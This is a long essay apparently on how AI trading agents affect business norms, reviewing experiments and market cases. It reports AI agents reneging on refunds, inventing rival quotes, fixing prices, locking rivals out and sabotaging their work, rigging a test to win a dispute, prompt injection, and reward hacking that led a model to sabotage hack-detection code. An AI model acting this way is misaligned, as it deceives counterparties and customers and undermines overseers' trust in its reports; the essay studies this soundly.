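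The models in these experiments were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are several generations old, so the obedience rates may no longer hold. The results on preventing obedience may last longer. Köbis and colleagues added warnings to the instructions, and three of the four models still mostly obeyed in the die-roll task after a general reminder about fairness and integrity. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's message, worked best. Such a ban requires someone to know the norm and write it down, but people leave some terms of a trade unwritten.

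The die-roll task also has no counterparty and no relationship to lose. People might be more careful with a supplier they had known for ten years. After trying the task with and without delegating, 74 percent said they would rather do it themselves in the future.

### When deciding in advance makes people fairer

Other experiments found that people behave more fairly when they instruct an agent to act for them than when they act directly. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch found this in several bargaining tasks, including the *ultimatum game*, in which one player offers the other a share of some money and neither gets anything if the other refuses.

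De Melo and colleagues had reasons to expect either result, since earlier studies disagreed. In one, by Barbara Grosz and colleagues, people negotiating through an agent were more demanding. But someone who programs an agent has to decide how it should respond to every possible offer, which encourages them to look for a consistent rule, and a norm such as splitting the money evenly is a convenient one. Even without a machine, people tend to make fairer offers if researchers ask them to plan for every case beforehand.

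The same three researchers later ran five experiments with 1,225 volunteers, which Carne describes in *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition*. The volunteers decided whether to run a car's air conditioner, a choice between their own comfort and the environment. In the first experiment, 96 Americans each played ten rounds with three others, according to Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* Half decided in the moment and half programmed the car ahead of time. Those who programmed the car left the air conditioner off more often.

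The researchers concluded that the immediate reward influences people somewhat less when they decide in advance. People who programmed the car remained more cooperative even when they could reprogram it between rounds, and the effect also appeared in an abstract game without cars. Jonathan Gratch says in the U.S. Army's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making* that the team had predicted more selfishness, based on earlier work on human intermediaries.

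Later tests used the *collective risk dilemma*, in which a group must reach a shared target or risk a loss. Groups did significantly better when members programmed an agent or chose a ready-made one, according to *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026). Their agents kept working toward the target, and people seemed less discouraged by a bad first round than when they played the game themselves.

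These results conflict less with those of Köbis and colleagues than they seem to. Delegation can hardly improve behavior when 95 percent of people are already honest, but it has more room to do so when many people choose to run the air conditioner. The instructions also differed. De Melo's volunteers had to say what their agent would do to other people in each situation, whereas someone who sets a dial toward profit doesn't have to think about anybody else. Writing explicit rules doesn't guarantee good behavior, though. People who wrote rules for the die rolls cheated more than those who reported in person, which Köbis and colleagues hadn't expected. The owner of the dress company would probably treat the sewing shop better if he had to decide in advance what his agent should do about puckered fabric than if he just asked it to save money.

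An agent can also influence its principal by giving advice. In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) had AI assistants try to persuade 1,283 people playing a collective risk game in small groups. Arguments for cooperating raised contributions, but the effect faded after a few rounds. Excuses for being selfish had a larger effect that lasted much longer. A purchasing agent that told the owner his supplier could easily afford another price cut would be giving him the same kind of excuse.

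### When machines take over the give-and-take

Reciprocity needs situations where one side can give way and the other can later return the favor. If machines handle those situations automatically, people may stop reciprocating even if no one has become more selfish. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) tested this in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*.

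Researchers paired 300 people online and gave each one a small robotic car to drive by remote control. The two cars faced each other on a single-lane track and would crash if neither gave way. In each of ten rounds, drivers earned up to $1.50 depending on how quickly they reached the other end, and leaving the road cut a car's speed by 75 percent. Let b be the value of a clear run and c the cost of leaving the road. Drivers who take turns giving way each earn b + (b − c) over two rounds, more than the 2(b − c) each would earn if both left the road every time.

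Some cars braked automatically before a collision, which gave the drivers more time to decide who would give way. Others automatically steered off the road at the last moment. With automatic steering, a driver is no worse off for never giving way. He gets a clear road if the other driver gives way, and if neither does, the machine steers both cars off the road and he loses no more than he usually would by giving way.

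| Type of car | Rounds spent taking turns, no messages | Rounds spent taking turns, messages allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

The messages "Go ahead" and "Thank you!" greatly increased turn-taking in manual cars and cars with only automatic braking. With automatic steering alone, turn-taking disappeared and drivers sent far fewer messages. Cars with both systems braked and then steered so slowly that taking turns would again have been the best strategy, yet drivers rarely did it, even when they could send messages. Shirado and colleagues suggest that people stop seeing a shared problem once a machine will solve it for them.

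Automatic steering also raised average earnings among drivers who could send messages, from about 56 cents a round in manual cars to 65 cents. So people can lose a norm of reciprocity without losing money, at least while the machine keeps working. In some other pairs, the researchers turned the automatic steering off after five rounds, and the drivers didn't start giving way significantly more often. There were only 15 of these pairs, and they had just five rounds to recover, so the norm might have returned with more time.

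Something similar could happen if the dress company's agent and the shop's agent automatically split the cost of every batch of spoiled fabric. Both firms might save money and avoid arguments, but neither owner would have done the other a favor. If a problem then came up that the agents couldn't settle, the owners would have had little practice at compromise.

### How people treat somebody else's agent

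People also respond when a machine acts for the person they are dealing with. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had 2,905 people play five short games for money. In some cases ChatGPT made the other player's decisions, but that player was still a real person who received the money.

| Decision | Toward a person | Toward ChatGPT acting for a person |
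|---|---|---|
| Trusted the other side with money | 74% | 62% |
| Returned after being trusted (out of 6) | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Cooperated when cheating would pay more | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperated when it paid only if both did | 76% | 70% |
| Picked the most common answer when trying to match | 69% | 60% |
| Offered in the ultimatum game (out of 10) | 4.81 | 4.53 |

The drops are modest but consistent. People expected less kindness from ChatGPT and worried less about treating it equally, while an index of their reciprocity hardly changed. Previous experience with ChatGPT didn't significantly reduce the effect. Letting players adjust the AI to their own preferences didn't help either, since the people they faced still didn't think the AI represented those players adequately.

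People were only partly right to be wary of ChatGPT. It always cooperated in both cooperation games and made more generous offers than people did, so average earnings rose in most of the games when it took part. But it returned little when someone trusted it. An honest agent might therefore improve the terms of trade and still get less cooperation than its principal would have got in person.

The experiment used the January 2023 version of ChatGPT and gave players no feedback between games, so they couldn't learn that ChatGPT was generous. A supplier who dealt with the same agent for a few months might learn this about it. Dvorak and colleagues say that repeated dealings could turn out differently.

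Many other studies have similar findings. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites a survey of more than 90 experiments, which found that people tend to act more selfishly when computer players are present. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* pools studies that compare human partners with artificial ones. It finds a medium-to-large drop in voluntary help and sharing with artificial partners, and a smaller drop in moral conduct and guilt.

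The size of the drop seems to depend partly on whom people think they are affecting. In an online experiment with 1,198 people, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023, *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*) found that participants reciprocated substantially more toward a machine when they knew a human would get its earnings than when they knew no human would. An agent that opened by naming the owner of the dress company might therefore be treated better than an anonymous one. It probably wouldn't get as much goodwill as the owner would, because the people who faced ChatGPT already knew it was playing for someone.

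### Known agents and suspected ones

Suspecting that an AI was making the other side's decision changed people's behavior much less than knowing it was. In some of Dvorak and colleagues' games, players knew only that the other side might have secretly handed its decision to ChatGPT. Most expected others to do so, and people did delegate 41 percent of their decisions, but players still behaved as they did toward a person. On an index of how much their choices benefited both sides, they scored 0.71 when unsure, 0.69 with a known person and 0.65 with a known AI.

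They also couldn't have told from the decisions alone which choices were ChatGPT's. A separate group of 647 people who tried did no better than chance in four of the five games. They did better when they could also read the reasons given, because ChatGPT's explanations were more technical than people's.

A firm that admits to using a trading agent may get less trust and cooperation, which gives it a reason to hide the agent. People delegated slightly more often when they could hide that they had done so. Dvorak and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires transparency about AI-generated content, and argue that disclosure needs support from measures that build trust, such as independent testing. Their players never found out whom they had faced, but the sewing shop's owner probably would sooner or later. If he had spent a year thanking the agent for its patience, he might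 well feel that the company had deceived him.

Fair conduct by the agent may solve part of the problem. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports games in which people cooperated with fair AI agents about as much as with other people, whether or not the researchers told them they were dealing with a machine. Neither selfish nor altruistic agents got that level of cooperation. Unlike the ChatGPT in Dvorak's games, these agents could communicate with the people they played against. So a trading agent's record of fair dealing and ability to communicate may matter more than whether it discloses that it is a machine.

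### Rent-setting software

Software now makes some decisions in American apartment rentals that staff used to make. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that gives landlords and their employees daily recommendations on rent, according to Associated Press' *New limits for a rent algorithm* (2025). The US Department of Justice sued the company, alleging that the recommendations drew on confidential data from competing landlords. The complaint quoted RealPage describing its products as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price," Common Dreams reports.

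The journalist Heather Vogell reported in *Rent Going Up? One Company's Algorithm Could Be Why* (2022) that one of the rent-setting software's developers thought leasing agents had too much empathy compared with computer-generated pricing. A leasing agent who knows that a tenant has just lost a job may ask for a smaller rent increase. That leniency is a small informal norm, and the developer regarded it as a flaw to correct. When software recommends the rent, the agent has less to decide, and she can blame the software if she doesn't want to be lenient.

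We can't infer from one developer's opinion how lenient leasing agents were before the software, or how often they overrode it. A White House report estimated that this kind of pricing cost renters nearly $4 billion in 2023, but nobody has separated the effect of less lenient staff from the effect of landlords sharing data, which is the main subject of the lawsuits.

RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025 without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to stop using competitors' nonpublic data to set rents. It must also remove or redesign features that restrict rent decreases or align competitors' prices, and a court-appointed monitor will check that it complies, ProPublica reports. The terms last seven years, though the law firm Reed Smith notes that they could end after four. A court approved the deal in May 2026. The headline of MLex's *RealPage settlement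 with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) describes the approval as final, but the summary describes it as preliminary.

The government had also sued six large landlords. A judge approved its settlement with one of them, Greystar, in March 2026 (Fowler, 2026, *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*). Another, LivCor, agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*.

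Renters brought their own class actions against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. In October 2026, a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The defendants who settled deny wrongdoing, and the court never decided who was right.

The federal settlement does little to restore the leasing agent's discretion. Removing features that restrict rent decreases will make it easier for the software to recommend a lower rent, but a landlord can still use software to set rents from its own records and tell staff not to make exceptions.

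## How AI agents themselves treat trust and norms when they trade

The erosion claim assumes that a trading agent pursues its objective and disregards everything else. Rent-setting software comes close to that description. An agent built on a language model might not, because it learned from the writing of people who haggle, apologize and compromise, and its developer has usually trained it to be honest and considerate as well as useful. How much this influences its behavior in a market seems to depend on its job. Agents that only represent someone have so far behaved fairly decently, while agents told to maximize profit have often cheated. Training a model on its results can also change its behavior in ways nobody asked for.

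### Trading for colleagues

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market the company set up in December 2025, in which agents running on its Claude models traded employees' belongings. Claude first spent less than ten minutes asking each of 69 volunteers what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how they wanted their agent to bargain. Each volunteer had $100 to spend. The agents then posted offers and haggled on the office messaging system, and the volunteers couldn't step in. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the volunteers met afterward to hand over the goods, which included a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls.

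The experiment used real goods, which is unusual in research on AI bargaining, and the exchange went smoothly. Participants rated the deals close to 4 on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). But the setting made good behavior easy. Everyone worked for the same company and might meet in the hallway the next day, and one participant reminded Claude that he wanted to be "thought of as nice and not a haggler." Because the agents traded within existing social ties, the experiment can't show how they would treat strangers.

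Anthropic ran three more copies of the market, in which no goods changed hands. In two of the four markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. People with Opus made about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12. In one trade between the same two people, a broken folding bike sold for $38 when Haiku represented the seller and $65 when Opus did.

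People didn't notice the difference, and gave Opus's deals an average fairness rating of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be chance.

Disapproval can't uphold a norm of fair dealing if nobody sees the breach. Suppose the dress company's agent runs on a stronger model than the sewing shop's. The shop could earn a little less on every order without either agent lying and without either owner feeling that anyone had behaved badly. The price gaps come from simulated markets, so nobody actually lost money.

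Instructions to bargain aggressively made little difference to prices. Sellers who gave them got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more. After Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices, the advantage shrank to about $1 and was no longer statistically significant. Buyers who gave such instructions didn't pay less. With only 69 people, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but it doesn't support the idea that a principal can get a better deal just by telling an agent to bargain harder.

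The agents also picked up some bad human habits. While two of them were arranging a free day out with an employee's dog, one excused a slow reply by claiming to have been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that the model was playing the part of a person chatting online. The lie benefited nobody, so it is hard to explain as the pursuit of an objective.

### The agents that gave way

A second experiment, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (published September 2026), gave the agents a clearer choice between their own principal and the group. Employees at six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then tried to trade for a book that each person would enjoy. Participants also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could check how well the agents understood their tastes.

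An agent's ranking agreed with its principal's on 61 percent of pairs of books, which Anthropic considers surprisingly good for so short a conversation. Still, ten books make 45 pairs, so the agents got around 27 right, compared with the 22 or 23 they would have got by guessing. Anthropic concludes that the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about their principals, and much less because of how they traded.

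Anthropic then re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the choice of model mattered more than the instructions. This time, however, agents told to be tough and unsparing did slightly better, according to *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relays a Financial Times report. Some of the more cooperative agents deliberately accepted books that were lower on their principals' lists so that every agent could get one.

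A pure optimizer wouldn't do that. But it was the principal who gave something up, going home with a less appealing book, and an agent that is generous with somebody else's property isn't obviously well behaved. The principals may have wanted this generosity, since the event was meant to get everyone a good summer read. In the dress company's case, the agent would have to know whether the owner would be pleased or furious that it had let the sewing shop keep a reasonable margin in a bad month.

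### What warmth earns

Tough bargaining can make the other side walk away, though this rarely happened among the book traders. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, held an international competition to write prompts for negotiating agents. They then ran more than 180,000 simulated negotiations between the agents and measured each agent's warmth and dominance.

Warm agents reached agreement more often, and their counterparts were more satisfied. Expressions of gratitude, a positive tone and frequent questions were all associated with more deals. But when negotiations ended in a deal, warm agents got a smaller share of the value and dominant agents got a larger one.

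Suppose a warm agent closes 90 of 100 negotiations and gains $50 from each deal, making $4,500. A dominant agent that gains $70 per deal but closes only 60 makes $4,200. If it closed 70, it would make $4,900, more than the warm agent. So whether a principal earns more with a warm agent depends on how many deals a dominant one would lose. The choice between them also depends on how much the principal values the counterparty's satisfaction, which might bring future orders that aren't included in the gains from a single negotiation.

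The satisfied counterparts were also AI agents, so their reported satisfaction is evidence of how a model describes a pleasant negotiation, but only weak evidence that a human supplier would offer a rush job next month. An agent can also be warm without acting in good faith. Some competitors found ways of winning that are unavailable to human negotiators. 凤凰网 mentions an agent that tried to extract private information from its counterpart by *prompt injection*, planting text that another model will take as an instruction.

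### Sellers who know more than their buyers

A car mechanic has many chances to cheat, because the mechanic knows whether the car needs an expensive part or a cheap adjustment, and the customer often can't tell even after the repair. Economists call such services *credence goods*. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated a market for credence goods in which OpenAI's GPT-5.1 played every role.

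Four sellers competed for four buyers. Each buyer was equally likely to have a big problem or a small one, and solving it was worth 10 to the buyer. An expensive treatment cost the seller 6 and solved either problem, while a cheap one cost 2 and solved only small problems. Sellers posted a price for each treatment and diagnosed every problem perfectly. They could then give the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. Buyers who stayed out of the market got 1.6.

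A buyer who expects sellers to cheat assumes that she will always pay the higher price and have her problem solved only half the time. If that price is 3, she earns 10/2 − 3 = 2 on average, slightly more than by staying out, and the seller earns 3 − 2 = 1. If the seller is instead honest and charges 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one, the buyer's problem always gets solved and she pays 5 on average, so she earns 10 − 5 = 5. The seller still earns 1, so honesty would double their combined earnings from 3 to 6.

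Erlei and Meub first ran 600 single-round markets. Sellers with no stated objective always intended to give the cheap treatment and charge the high price, which averaged 8. Buyers would have lost 3 on average by accepting, and none did. When a liability rule forced sellers to solve the problem, every buyer traded. Sellers with no stated objective then charged 8 for either treatment, so each of their buyers gained 2.

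The researchers also used one sentence to change the sellers' objective. Some sellers had to maximize their own payoff, some to care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer, and others to maximize the two sides' total payoff. In a longer version, the same agents traded for 16 rounds. The table shows how often sellers left a big problem unsolved, next to the results of a 2011 experiment with people by Uwe Dulleck, Rudolf Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter.

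| Sellers | Buyers couldn't recognize sellers | Buyers could recognize sellers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 64% |
| GPT-5.1, no objective | nearly 100% | 87% |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 2% | 5% |
| GPT-5.1, total payoff | 6% | 3% |

People cheat often but not always, since some are honest and some are honest part of the time. The AI sellers cheated nearly always or hardly ever, depending on one sentence in their instructions. A short instruction made them honest, which doesn't fit the idea that agents are selfish by nature. But honesty wasn't their default, since sellers given no objective cheated about as much as those told to be selfish.

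That last result may be partly due to how the researchers presented the task. They called the two sides Player A and Player B, never mentioned mechanics or doctors, and told the model to find a strategy for the game. A model could reasonably have seen undertreatment as a move the rules allowed, like bluffing in poker. The same model might be more careful with a customer who had described the noise her car was making.

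Instructions barely mattered in Project Deal, but this contrasts less with Erlei and Meub's results than it seems to, because the two studies varied different kinds of instruction. Anthropic's volunteers chose a bargaining style for an agent that had few ways to cheat, and Anthropic measured the effect on prices. Erlei and Meub chose the agent's goal, in a market where the seller could cheat every customer.

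### Buyers who kept coming back

In the 16-round markets, prices fell over the first few rounds, and from about the fourth round almost every buyer took part. They kept buying from sellers who had cheated them as long as the price was low. When the sellers were selfish and the buyers could recognize them, the four buyers together earned about $55 over the 16 rounds, less than the roughly $102 they would have earned by staying out of the market.

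Repeated dealing leads traders to keep their promises only if the partners they cheat leave, and Erlei and Meub's buyers mostly stayed. The agents in Diagon did seek out reliable partners, but they could look up how everyone else had behaved, whereas the buyers had only their own experience.

The buyers also misread what a seller's prices implied. In one set of single-round markets, a rule prevented sellers from charging for a treatment they hadn't given. Sellers with no objective priced the cheap treatment at 4 and the expensive one at 7 on average, so they earned 2 on the first and 1 on the second. A calculating buyer would see that such a seller will always choose the cheap treatment, which is worth 10/2 − 4 = 1 to her, less than the 1.6 she gets by staying out. Every buyer accepted anyway. The rule reliably helped people in the 2011 experiment, but it often did nothing for the agents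 or made them worse off.

Even so, without the rule and with unrecognizable sellers, the agents' markets with no stated objective achieved 47 percent of the possible gains from trade, compared with 13 percent for people. Erlei and Meub attribute this to much lower prices and to how badly people do in such markets. The comparison is slightly uneven because the human sellers had a fallback of 1.6 and the AI sellers had none.

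However, honesty did little to raise the sellers' earnings. In those markets, sellers with no objective earned about 2 per round on average, those who cared about fairness earned nothing, and those who cared about the total lost money, largely because they charged so little. A firm that chose agents only by their earnings would pick one that cheats.

Newer models may be harder to fool. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an August 2026 test in which an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The agent had no warning that a scout might lie, but the reports overlapped, so it could in principle catch the liar by comparing them. At higher rates of lying, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, while Claude Sonnet models fell to 62 percent.

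### Running a business for profit

Most businesses would want an agent to do more than quote two prices. Vending-Bench, a test by Andon Labs, has a model run a simulated vending-machine business for a year. The model orders stock, writes to suppliers and handles complaints. In the second version, the model is told to do whatever it takes to maximize its bank balance.

In February 2026, Andon Labs published results for Claude Opus 4.6, which ended the year with about $8,000, more than any earlier model. It did this partly by breaking the two norms that nearly all of Macaulay's businessmen accepted, keeping commitments and standing behind one's product. It promised a refund to a customer who had bought an expired snack, then kept the money. It also falsely told suppliers that it bought only from them, and invented rival quotes to get discounts. In a review of its year, it listed avoiding refunds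 among the strategies that had worked.

Andon Labs also runs a version in which several models operate competing machines. In that version, Opus 4.6 persuaded its three rivals to fix prices, including $2.50 for standard items. When one rival ran short of stock, Opus 4.6 sold it supplies at a large markup. The dress company and the sewing shop trust each other not to exploit an emergency in this way.

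All the customers, suppliers and sales were simulated, and some of the model's notes suggested that it knew this, so its behavior doesn't show how it would treat real people. The order to do whatever it takes also comes close to an order to ignore norms, and a careful firm wouldn't give it. Anthropic has since released several newer models, which may behave differently.

In real shops, agents have tended to fail by being too generous. *Anthropic's Three Experiments Letting Claude Do Business* (2026) reports that Claude lost money running a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal talked an AI shopkeeper into giving away all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). These shops used different models and instructions from the simulations, and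 their customers enjoyed testing them, so the comparison can't show that dealing with real people makes agents behave better. It does suggest that an agent's disposition to please can outweigh its objective. A supplier might gain from that weakness but could hardly rely on it as a norm.

Price fixing is easier to reproduce. In the August 2026 report, Anthropic put between three and eight profit-maximizing Claude agents in a market where each paid a wholesale price of 10. With a private message channel, they began to collude almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Such cooperation requires the sellers to rely on one another as much as Granovetter's bid riggers did, so an agent can be a dependable partner to its rivals at its customers' expense.

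Agents seem to behave worse when they are losing money. In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) had agents run simulated small businesses with instructions to make money. Many of the businesses went bankrupt. Financial pressure changed which tools the agents used and how often, and the options that offered a struggling agent a way out were often harmful, such as dealings on the dark web. The researchers chose which options to offer, so the results don't show how often agents would seek out crime unprompted. Still, a failing business has little future trade to protect, and the theory of repeat dealing predicts that people would also behave badly in that position.

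Dividing work among agents may have a similar effect. In Anthropic's simulations of 12 consulting and software tasks, organizations made of AI agents scored better on business measures but lagged on ethics, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Business Scores Rose as AI Teams' Ethics Lagged* (2026).

### When two principals want different things

Agents can also mistreat each other without a profit motive, because their instructions conflict. In another of its August 2026 experiments, Anthropic gave three copies of a model the job of rewriting the same program, each in a different language, and didn't tell any of them about the others. The agents soon assumed that somebody was obstructing them on purpose. They locked one another out of accounts and wrote programs, some disguised as another agent's, to shut down their rivals' work.

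How the conflict ended depended heavily on the model. In most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, it ended by force or did not end. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of the 120 runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out and then relented. Agents apologized, removed their malicious programs and asked for a human to decide. The experiment involved no trade, but two trading agents with incompatible instructions could have a similar conflict over a late delivery.

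Agents can settle a dispute peacefully and still fail their users. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to settle their dispute by testing which programming language ran fastest. One agent looked for a test that would seem neutral but favor its own language. The losers then accepted the result and abandoned what their users had asked for. People often settle disputes this way too, but a purchasing manager would normally call her boss before conceding.

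Anthropic concludes that its models understand in the abstract that other parties have their own motives, but lack the disposition to act on this without prompting. The tests of unstated requirements described earlier showed the same gap between knowing and acting.

### Training on the sale

An instruction to maximize profit affects a model only while it is in the prompt, but training changes the model itself, and those changes carry over to later tasks. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied the effects of training models to win over an audience, using two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. In the sales task, the models wrote competing pitches for a product, simulated customers chose between them, and the researchers trained the models on the winning pitches.

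In one comparison, a 6.3 percent rise in sales came with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing. The same pattern appeared when models were trained to win simulated votes or attention on social media. In an election task, a 4.9 percent gain in vote share came with 22.3 percent more disinformation. This happened in all of these tasks even though the models were instructed to stay truthful.

The training rewarded sales rather than lying itself, but exaggeration increases sales, so the training strengthened it along with better writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom's contractor neglects courtesy for the same reason. The percentages are relative increases, so we can't tell from them how common deception was to begin with. If it was rare, it would still be rare after a 14 percent increase. The simulated customers also never received the products. Real customers would find out that a jacket wasn't waterproof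 and might not come back, so a reward that included returns and repeat orders would have penalized some of the same pitches.

Anthropic researchers showed in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) that training can affect far more than the behavior that earned the reward. *Reward hacking* means collecting the reward without doing the task. For example, a model asked to write a program that passes certain tests might instead write one that quits early in a way the testing software records as a pass.

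The researchers first taught a model about such tricks, through documents or instructions, and then trained it on real programming exercises where the tricks worked. As they expected, it learned to cheat. At about the same point in training, it also began to cooperate with malicious users and reason about harmful goals, although the exercises had never rewarded such behavior. When the researchers asked it to work on the code for a project to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time.

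Ordinary chat-based safety training only partly fixed this. The model then behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when working on tasks as an agent. A firm that tested such a model only through conversation before putting it in charge of purchasing would have missed the problem.

The most effective method, which the researchers call *inoculation prompting*, was to tell the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, for example because it would help them understand the exercises. The model still cheated in more than 99 percent of cases, but its other misconduct fell by 75 to 90 percent. Their explanation is that the model has learned from human writing that people who cheat tend to be untrustworthy in other ways. On this account, a model rewarded for forbidden cheating takes on the rest of that character, which is less likely when the cheating is permitted because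 it then implies nothing about character.

### How far this resembles crowding out

Anthropic's result and one explanation of the Haifa day-care experiment both suggest that the meaning of an act can matter as much as the reward for it. On that explanation, the fine made lateness something parents could buy. Similarly, one sentence in Anthropic's experiment changed the meaning of cheating from a betrayal to part of the exercise.

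But the change of meaning had opposite effects. In Haifa, it seems to have weakened the norm of punctuality. In the training experiment, permission didn't change how much the model cheated, but it protected the model's other norms. Nobody measured whether the Haifa parents became less considerate towards the teachers in other ways, so we don't know whether the fine, like the permission, limited the damage to one norm.

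The causes also differ. A person may take a fine as an insult, but a model in training isn't reacting to one. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make rewarded behavior more likely, and related behavior shifts too. The formula for lost goodwill therefore doesn't apply to models, and these experiments don't show that the best-behaved models have the most to lose, as the most generous people do.

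Inoculation prompting also wouldn't help much if a firm treated it as a general license. The researchers gave permission during training and then tested the model without it. A firm that told its deployed agent that it could bluff would mostly get more bluffing, just as Köbis and colleagues' AI agents usually obeyed requests to cheat. Even a correctly inoculated agent keeps the habit that earned the reward. If the dress company trained an agent on savings and told it throughout that invented quotes were part of the exercise, the agent might not go on to falsify invoices, but it might well keep inventing quotes, which would cost the sewing shop money.

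The two kinds of damage also call for different repairs. After the Haifa centers dropped the fine, parents did not become as punctual as they had been before it. A developer, however, can keep a copy of a model from before the training, compare how the two versions handle the same supplier's complaint, and go back to the old one if the new one has learned to break promises. The supplier will still remember the invented quotes, whichever model writes to him next.

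## How the loss of a norm can spread through a market

A supplier who remembers that one company invented quotes may begin to doubt the quotes he gets from everyone else. If he then stops doing favors for his other customers, the norm has weakened in dealings the agent had no part in. The last step in the erosion claim depends on some process like this.

### People who cooperate if others do

A *conditional cooperator* is a person who follows a norm as long as they expect enough others to follow it. *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001) reports an experiment to find out how common such people are. The researchers put 44 students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens to keep or give to a shared project. Each token given to the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, including the giver. The group received 1.6 tokens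 in total, but the giver got back only 0.4, so a selfish person would give nothing.

The students said how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the other three. The researchers acted on these answers for one randomly chosen member of each group, so any answer could cost real money. Because the students played only once, nobody could gain by building a reputation.

In the experiment by Fischbacher and colleagues, half the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. About 30 percent gave nothing whatever the others gave, and 14 percent roughly matched the others up to ten tokens but gave less as the others went above that. Benedikt Herrmann and Christian Thöni later repeated the experiment in Russia and found a similar share of conditional cooperators, though the shares of the other types differed.

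Most of the conditional cooperators also gave less than the others did. Only four students always matched the others exactly, and only about 12 percent of the conditional cooperators' answers were above the others' average. If everyone gives 80 percent of what the group gave last time, contributions that start at ten tokens each will fall to 8, then 6.4, then about 5, even if nobody becomes more selfish. Fischbacher and colleagues suggest that this is why contributions fall in nearly all repeated games of this kind.

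### A tipping point in a market with agents

Many business norms involve a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to call about bad fabric or just sew it. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) analyzed such choices using each person's threshold, the share of others who must do something before that person will do it too.

His main example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot. One person will riot alone, one will join if there is already one rioter, one needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, the second joins in, and soon all 100 are rioting. If the person who needed one other rioter needs two instead, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody follows. The two crowds are almost identical, so it is risky to infer what people are like from what a crowd does.

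The same reasoning works for abandoning a norm. Imagine 100 garment traders who decide each month whether to keep the norm of calling about bad fabric. Each person keeps it if the share of all traders who kept it last month meets that person's threshold, and the thresholds are spread evenly from 20 to 80 percent. If x is last month's share, the share of people who keep the norm this month is

(x − 0.2)/0.6,

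or nobody if x is below 0.2 and everybody if it is above 0.8.

If agents that never keep the norm replace 20 of the people, the other 80 traders still keep it. That is just enough for the most demanding person, so nobody else stops. With 22 agents, only 78 percent of traders keep the norm, and the few people with thresholds above 78 percent stop keeping it. The share then falls below what the next few people require, so they stop too, and the losses grow.

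| Month | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traders out of 100 who keep the norm | 78 | 72 | 62 | 45 | 16 | 0 |

A study of this market in its second month would find that the norm had barely weakened. The agents behave the same way throughout, and most of the loss of the norm comes from people reacting to other people.

Agents too few to start a collapse still make the norm less able to survive a shock. If a is the agents' share of the market, the norm collapses once the share of traders keeping it falls below 0.2(1 − a)/(0.4 − a).

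| Agents that never keep the norm | Traders who keep it if every person does | Level below which it unravels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50% |
| 10% | 90% | 60% |
| 20% | 80% | 80% |

If a scandal briefly cut the share of honest traders to 55 percent, the norm would recover in a market without AI agents but disappear in one where agents made up a tenth of the traders.

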